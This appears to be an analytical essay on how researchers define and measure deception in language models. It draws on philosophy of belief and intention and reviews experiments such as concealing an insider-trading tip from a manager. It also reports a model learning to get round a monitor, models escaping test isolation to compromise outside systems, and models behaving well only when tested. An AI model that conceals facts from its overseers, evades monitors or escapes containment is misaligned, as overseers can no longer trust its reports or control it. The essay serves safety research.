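Before changing a belief, researchers need evidence that the model has it. They usually ask the model about the same fact in another context and assume that its belief is the same there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives examples where this assumption looks wrong. In one, Google's model Gemini was told in its instructions that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. It kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning, and usually stopped only when the user presented convincing evidence. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. So the original instruction may have changed what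 Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answers were mistaken but not dishonest.

In another example from the same work, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who knew about a breach at a facility under the White House. The President asked whether the documents there were secure, and Gemini said they were. The test that included this example would count the answer as dishonest. But Gemini also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks false lines on stage does not deceive the audience, and Gemini may have been doing something similar.

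These ambiguities are harder to resolve for language models than for animals. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can often infer what it believes from what it does. We know less about what a model wants. If it gives a false count, it may have the right count and want to mislead, or have the wrong count and want to help. A chatbot's only actions are its words, but a model that also does practical work gives us more evidence. If it told the inspector there were fewer than five warnings and then ordered parts to fix all seven faults, a miscount would be unlikely.

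Researchers have also tried to give models known beliefs by training them on documents from an invented world. This sometimes works, but less well for implausible beliefs. To check whether it worked, they have to question the model in many contexts, as they would for a belief it already had.

### Whether a belief can change alone

The constitutive objection would remain even if we knew exactly what the model believed. Believing that the log contains seven warnings normally involves being ready to infer that it contains more than five, to say "seven" to someone you want to inform, and to be surprised by a summary that lists three. If all these tendencies were missing, it would be hard to say what the belief was. On this view, the tendencies are part of the belief, as going to Mass is part of being Catholic, so a causal diagram that draws arrows from the belief to them is mistaken.

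Deception is even more clearly tied to belief. Under Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition, a system deceives someone about a proposition only if it does not itself believe the proposition. Suppose an edit makes the model believe that there were three warnings, and it still tells the inspector that there were fewer than five. The model is now making an honest mistake. The edit ended the deception without changing the answer, because the model's lack of belief in the answer was part of what made it deceptive.

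Edits to facts stored in a model's weights give some idea of how closely its beliefs are connected. Makelov and colleagues cite studies which found that changing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it. After an edit, a model might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still send tourists to Paris to see it. One interpretation is that the edit changed only how the model completes a sentence, so the model never acquired the new belief. Another is that the model did acquire the belief, but its beliefs are poorly connected. We need a view about what a belief is to choose between these interpretations.

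Research on people faces a related difficulty. Under the philosopher James Woodward's theory, an intervention on a cause must affect the outcome only through that cause. An intervention that also changes other causes is called "fat-handed". *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* responds to critics who say that experiments to find out what a mechanism consists of cannot avoid fat-handed interventions. The worry arises because nobody can change a whole without changing at least one of its parts. *The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology* argues that researchers can isolate one psychological mechanism from the others only to a limited extent, because the whole mind reacts to an event.

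Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, is more optimistic. In one kind of experiment, volunteers see a pickpocket in a black hat and are later told that the hat was red. When asked what they saw, they tend to report a red hat. Eronen regards the false information as an intervention on a specific belief, with random assignment controlling for other factors. But random assignment only balances differences that volunteers already had. The false information could also make them doubt their memory in general, or want to agree with the experimenter, and random assignment would not remove these effects. With a language model, researchers could at least look for such side effects by making the same edit many times and asking a different question each time.

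Eronen also replies to the constitutive objection. He argues that beliefs, as Dennett understands them, can be real causes without being particular states of the brain. If Jim wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen, he goes there. If he believed it had run out, he would probably go to the cafeteria. Changing Jim's belief would change what he does, even if no single part of his brain stores the belief.

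A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, can add that connected changes are a sign of success. If we change the model's belief about the log, its inferences about the number of warnings and its advice about repairs ought to change too, while its goals and its beliefs about other machines ought to stay the same. Researchers can test for both, and an edit can succeed by degrees. But the functionalist must then accept that no activation is identical to the belief. Steering is therefore only one way to change a belief, and giving the model new evidence may be a better one.

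Some philosophers doubt that beliefs need rational connections. *Against Explanatory Minimalism in Psychiatry* quotes one argument for this view, that we expect such connections only out of habit, and notes that dropping the requirement seems to make delusions easier to explain. By the same reasoning, a model could believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and still send tourists to Paris. That may be right, but a belief that affected one sentence and nothing else would do little to explain why the model misled the inspector.

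### How the problem compares with race

Identity is much less of a problem for models than for people. It is unclear whether Jamal would still be Jamal if he were white, but editing a model's activations leaves its weights, its prompt and everything it computed before the edit unchanged.

Counterfactuals about a person's ethnicity and a model's beliefs are both ambiguous. "If Nora had not been Latina" could refer to a change in her file, her career or her childhood. "If the model had believed there were three warnings" could mean deleting four warnings from the log, telling the model that four were duplicates, or patching in activations from a shorter log. These changes might lead to different answers. Researchers can't change Nora's childhood, but they can try all three changes on the same model, and if the answers agree, the ambiguity doesn't matter.

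The constitutive objection may be harder to avoid for belief than for race. If race consists partly of social patterns, those patterns remain in place when an experimenter changes the name on one résumé, so a test of a single hiring decision can survive the objection even if a causal model of a whole society cannot. But the connections that make up a model's belief are mostly inside the model being edited. A single edit can break the connections that made the state a belief about the log, so studying one case at a time does not avoid the objection.

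However, those connections are easier to examine. Nobody can list every social fact that helps make someone black or white and then check which of them a policy would alter. After editing a model, researchers can check thousands of its answers for unintended changes, though they cannot check every possible answer and might miss a change that matters. They could still learn that the steered model reports seven warnings, counts no better than before on other logs, and answers unrelated questions as it did before. This would make a miscount a much less likely explanation, even if nobody could say that the edit had changed exactly one intention.

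## Which comparison makes an answer deceptive

A researcher who could read a model's beliefs perfectly would still have to decide what to compare the model's answer with. Ward and colleagues define an agent as intending an outcome if some other policy would have served the agent just as well if that outcome had been guaranteed. Whether the answer counts as deceptive can depend on which policy we choose for comparison, and on which ways of influencing a listener we find acceptable. The second choice is much like deciding which causal paths to permit in definitions of fairness.

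### What else the agent could have said

Suppose a hotel's booking assistant knows builders are working next door, while a customer assumes the hotel is quiet. The assistant describes the rooms, doesn't mention the builders, and earns 10 points when the customer books. The table compares this reply with two others.

| Compared with | Points it would have earned | Points if the customer were certain to book | Did the assistant intend to get the booking? |
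| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioning the builders | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Praising the breakfast instead of the rooms | 10 | 10 | No |

If the customer had been certain to book, mentioning the builders would also have earned the assistant 10 points, so the booking explains why the assistant left them out. Praising the breakfast would have earned 10 points even without that certainty, so the booking does not explain why the assistant described the rooms instead. Deception requires intention, so the same answer is deceptive when compared with mentioning the builders but not when compared with praising the breakfast.

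Likewise, in the war game, the weak defender counts as deceiving the attacker if we compare it with an honest defender, which would have retreated, but not if we compare it only with policies that also defend when weak. Sahbane and colleagues' program for detecting deception therefore needs a reference policy as an input.

An obvious solution is to compare what the agent did with everything it could have done. Ward and colleagues' definition allows this, because it uses a set of alternative policies and only one of them has to pass the test. The assistant could have mentioned the builders, so it deceived the customer. But it could also have mentioned a cheaper hotel across the road. If the customer wrongly assumes that the assistant's hotel is the cheapest, its silence about the competitor also counts as deception. Few people would call that silence deceptive in a hotel's own assistant, though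 they might if the customer had paid for independent advice. The two cases differ in what the assistant owes the customer, which the payoffs don't specify.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, which Ward and colleagues build on, face a similar problem with blame. They compare an action with every available alternative but reduce the blame if the better action was costly. We do not usually blame Bob for Tom's death, for example, if Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself. For each alternative,

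blame = (how much the action raised the chance of the bad outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N.

Suppose that mentioning the builders would have cut the customer's chance of a false belief from 90% to 10%, at an extra cost of 5 points. The blame is 0.4 if N is 10 and 0.76 if N is 100. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective and that which costs to count depends partly on the modeller.

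### Which ways of influencing a belief are acceptable

An agent can pursue the same intended outcome by good or bad means. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that scores 1 if a user keeps watching and 0 otherwise. It can always keep the user watching, either by showing whichever of comedy and drama the user prefers or by showing addictive material. Compared with a system that shows comedy to everyone, it intends to keep drama lovers watching whichever method it uses, so the definition of intention alone doesn't separate good service from manipulation.

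Persuasion raises the same problem. A medical assistant might get a patient to take her tablets by explaining the evidence or by inventing a danger. In a simple causal diagram, both methods follow the same path, from the message to the patient's belief to her decision. Training that removed this path would remove the incentive to lie, but Sahbane and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way would not learn to persuade or teach either. We could divide the path into one part for evidence and another for falsehoods, but someone would then have to decide which part covers a true but very unusual story about a patient who refused the tablets and died.

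Farquhar and colleagues leave such decisions to the designer. In their simulated recommendation system, they removed the incentive to change users' tastes but let the system build users' loyalty, because they considered it fine to earn loyalty through good service. The designer also chooses a default for comparison, which could be how tastes would develop under random recommendations, how they would probably drift anyway, or what they are now. The three defaults gave similar results in the simulation, but they might not elsewhere.

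Omission is harder to represent in a causal diagram because there is no message to trace. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, by Abdulhai and colleagues, reviews a disagreement among philosophers. Some think we can deceive people by letting them keep a false belief or by preventing them from acquiring a true one. Others think the deceiver must create the false belief.

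Sometimes the listener has agreed to the falsehoods. Poker players, for example, expect their opponents to bluff. Role-play is less clear, as with Gemini's secret service agent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often put language models in such fictional situations because the usual assistant persona has rarely deceived anyone without encouragement. We might excuse falsehoods told in character, but only if everyone who relies on them knows about the fiction.

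### Four questions about a false answer

Shkolnikov's experiments, published in September 2026, separate four claims that a false answer might seem to support. The first is that the model had committed itself to something earlier and is now misreporting it. The second is that the model preferred the false answer, rather than a random step picking it. The third is that it preferred the answer because it would mislead someone. The fourth is that the strategy came from the model itself rather than from its instructions or training. Shkolnikov tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured their preferences from the scores they gave to possible answers.

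To test whether models commit to a choice before they are asked about it, Shkolnikov showed them ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every game had the same text up to that point, so each model was in the same state every time and could not have chosen differently in different games. When the models were later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten options and changed from one question to the next. Earlier researchers had interpreted such changes as changes of belief. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that option about 99.9% probability, and the changes almost disappeared. A model that first says 3 and later says 7 may therefore not be lying, because it may never have chosen an option.

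As the equipment-log test showed, a random step can override a model's preference for the true answer. That step could have picked the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. Shkolnikov also had an outside program choose between the answers at random, without access to the log. The program returned the false answer about 53% of the time, and readers could not have told from the transcripts that the model had played no part in the choice.

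The third test used a story about insider trading. Alpha, an automated trading system, gets a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. Its manager, Amy, then asks about the trade. In one version Amy knows only what Alpha reports, and in the other she already knows about the tip. Alpha's answer doesn't affect its profits in either version. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the models' preference for concealing the tip.

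| Change to the prompt | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amy does not already know, average | 33 | 13 |
| Amy does not already know, positively framed questions | 59 | 25 |
| Amy does not already know, negatively framed questions | 8 | 1 |
| Prompt supplies the tactic as well as the objective | 48 | 24 |

The answer that conceals the tip is "no" when the question asks whether private information reached Alpha before the announcement (positive framing), and "yes" when it asks whether the merger was unknown to Alpha until then (negative framing). The effect is larger under positive framing, as it would be if Amy's ignorance also made the models readier to say "no" to anything. Averaging the two framings removes that tendency if the two effects add. But Qwen's effect almost vanishes under negative framing, so it is weak evidence of a general tendency to mislead people who can be misled.

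The prompt's wording may instead explain the effect. When Amy already knows, the prompt includes the statement that the merger "was communicated to you before it was public", which nearly answers her question. This may have reminded the models of the truth rather than made concealment pointless. Shkolnikov's follow-up varied how much evidence Amy had and whether she would read the report, but it did not establish that the chance of changing her belief caused the effect.

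Shkolnikov also varied whether concealment would protect the profits or lose them. When concealment protected the profits, telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment under positive framing by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. The instruction still increased concealment by 3 and 4 points when concealment would lose the profits, although a system pursuing returns should then have become more open. However, the models had done poorly on questions that checked whether they understood which answer would lose money. In another comparison, the prompt gave the model a score of its own, separate from Alpha's profits. The score affected concealment by 6 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, while the profits affected it by 1 and 3, but the models had again represented the profits less reliably. Shkolnikov treats both comparisons as exploratory.

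The last experiment was about where the strategy came from. One prompt gave Alpha the objective of keeping its profits and stated that naming the source would forfeit them. Another added the tactic of crediting the trade to public analysis and not mentioning the source. This increased concealment by 48 and 24 points. When the models reasoned before answering, about 87% of their reasoning revealed the answer, so Shkolnikov cut it off before that point. The gaps between the two prompts were then about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. Shkolnikov did not preregister this experiment and set some of the analysis rules after data collection began.

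These gaps show that a motive to conceal is not equivalent to an instruction to conceal. They don't rule out that models can work out the tactic themselves, and a model that conceals the tip without being told to may have learned to do so in training. Because Amy is fictional, the experiments measure a preference for concealment, not whether anyone came to believe something false.

### Inferring a hidden aim from mistakes

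Zhaomin Wu and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tested models without giving them a motive to deceive, and tried to infer one from their errors. They gave 16 models facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. Some chains were complete, and others lacked a link. The researchers argue that a model whose only aim is to be correct should do equally well on both, and they call a persistent difference "deceptive intention". For broken chains, they also asked a shorter question that depended on the same missing link. If a model got the long question wrong and the short one right, they counted this as "deceptive behavior", because they assume that easy questions reveal what a model believes. They also asked each question in reverse to cancel out any preference for "yes" or "no".

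Both measures rose with chain length for most models, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Wu and colleagues concede that neither measure is enough alone. A systematic error could produce the difference between complete and broken chains, and a model that guesses on hard questions could contradict itself on easy ones. They consider high scores on both strong evidence of deception.

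But one ordinary weakness could produce both scores. Suppose a model loses track of long chains and then assumes, 80% of the time, that the two people are connected. It gets 80% of the complete chains right but only 20% of the broken ones. If it also gets 90% of the short questions right, regardless of how it answered the long ones, it contradicts itself on 72% of the broken chains. Both problems would disappear on chains short enough for the model to follow. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that inconsistency caused by limited ability is not necessarily deception.

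The study shows that many models make lopsided errors and can often answer an easier question about the same facts. Shkolnikov objects that it doesn't show that the model gains by misleading anyone, and that the later question puts the model in a different state from the one that produced the original answer. A better test of deception would vary whether the person asking already knew the answer and measure whether the errors changed.

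*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) partly answers the objection about later questions by showing models their earlier answers in a new conversation, without the instructions that produced them. Under neutral prompts, two models rated their belief in answers flagged as deceptive at 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for other answers, so the original conversation was not the only reason for the low ratings. But the ratings don't show what the models believed when they first answered. A student can reread her work and spot a mistake she missed while writing it. The paper describes this as a result about behaviour.

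### Measuring what the listener comes to believe

Abdulhai and colleagues ignore the speaker's aims and measure how far a conversation moves the listener from the truth. They list the relevant facts, estimate how strongly the listener believes each of them before and after, and calculate

misalignment = (final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth)/number of the speaker's messages.

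Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a house has a garage, but it has none. The seller sends one message.

| The seller | Buyer's belief afterwards | Compared with before | Compared with an honest seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims there is a garage | 95% | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Does not mention it | 80% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Admits there is none | 5% | −0.75 | 0 |

Abdulhai and colleagues' measure gives the figures in the third column, so a seller who silently exploits the buyer's mistake scores zero. If we instead compare the buyer's belief with what an honest seller would have told her, silence is nearly as misleading as the lie. To make this comparison, we have to decide which facts an honest seller would mention, as in the hotel example.

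The measure detects true statements that mislead and gives no weight to lies that nobody believes. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated with the measure at 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures. But a seller who mistakenly believed that the house had a garage would get the same score as one who lied about it. This matters less in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiments, where the seller's prompt listed the house's true features. The listeners were also language models, so the results may not carry over to human buyers.

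Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a model to keep the measure low in the house-selling task. It scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version of the same model. It also did worse at the task, with an average reward of 0.40 compared with 0.53.

### Whether safety decisions need more than this

This training reduced misleading behaviour without anyone settling what the model intended. Someone deciding whether to release a system could reasonably argue that only functional deception, the effect on people's beliefs, matters. A customer kept awake by builders is just as badly off if the booking assistant meant no harm. Shkolnikov accepts that functional deception can be harmful, and discusses an incident in July 2026 in which AI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and compromised other organisations' systems. Because the test had given the models their objective,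 Shkolnikov sees no evidence of malicious agency, but strong evidence of a risk to control, which is reason enough for better safeguards.

The cause still affects how developers can fix the problem. If the random step picked the false answer, they can change how the program selects its words. If the prompt supplied the tactic, they can rewrite the prompt. But a tactic that came from training may reappear under other prompts.

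The reason a model says something false also affects how far we can trust tests. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that developers can reduce flattery by measuring it and adjusting the training, whether or not the model means to deceive. But a model that deceives strategically and recognises tests might behave well only during them. They also compare kinds of deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly does not believe it, that suggests habit, whereas a poker player would stop bluffing an opponent who could see the cards. For the same reason, it is useful to vary whether Amy already knows, although Shkolnikov's version of the test was inconclusive.

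Whether the goal is the model's own seems less important. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". The model hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user said the word, and kept hinting when the user said "apple". By their test, it intended the outcome even though the goal came from the prompt. A model that pursued a fraudster's goal as flexibly would also be dangerous.

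Shkolnikov's standard for a model's own objective may also be impossible to meet, because it excludes any behaviour that prompts, training or surrounding software could explain, and everything a language model does comes from such sources. Where a behaviour comes from still matters for deciding whom to hold responsible. Starace and colleagues assess intent at the level of design, so an outcome counts as intentional if developers built the algorithm to cause it. An investigator could apply this to the hotel by asking whether its managers had told the assistant not to mention the builders.

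### How far the comparison with fairness goes

Conversation records cannot show that a hotel's assistant should mention the builders but not a cheaper competitor, just as admissions records cannot show whether department choice is an acceptable route. If a company can choose the reference policy after seeing the results, it can clear almost any assistant of deception by comparing it only with others that would have been equally silent. Auditors should therefore decide in advance which facts the assistant ought to disclose, just as they should agree on causal diagrams before testing for discrimination.

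Definitions of deception have an advantage over definitions of fairness because they can use the truth as a baseline. Whether builders are working next door doesn't depend on anyone's moral views, so people who disagree about the assistant's duties can still agree that the customer was mistaken. They may disagree about what share of women a fair university would admit. Researchers can also test part of a claim about intention by telling the model that the customer has already booked and seeing whether it now mentions the builders. This is much easier than finding out how Jamal's life would have gone if he had been white.

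Consent also works differently for deception and discrimination. A poker player agrees to face bluffs, which makes an otherwise objectionable route acceptable in that game, but applying to an employer known for racial discrimination does not make the discrimination acceptable.

Evidence that a system is discriminatory may not show whether it is also deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second model, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. An auditor could establish discrimination by changing the nationality on an application and showing that this affected the decision through the summary. This test would not settle whether the model had deceived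 the monitor, because the model might have planned to hide what it was doing or might just have learned to write harshly about some nationalities. The rejected applicants are equally badly off in both cases, but a model that had planned to hide its behaviour would be more likely to find a way round the next monitor.
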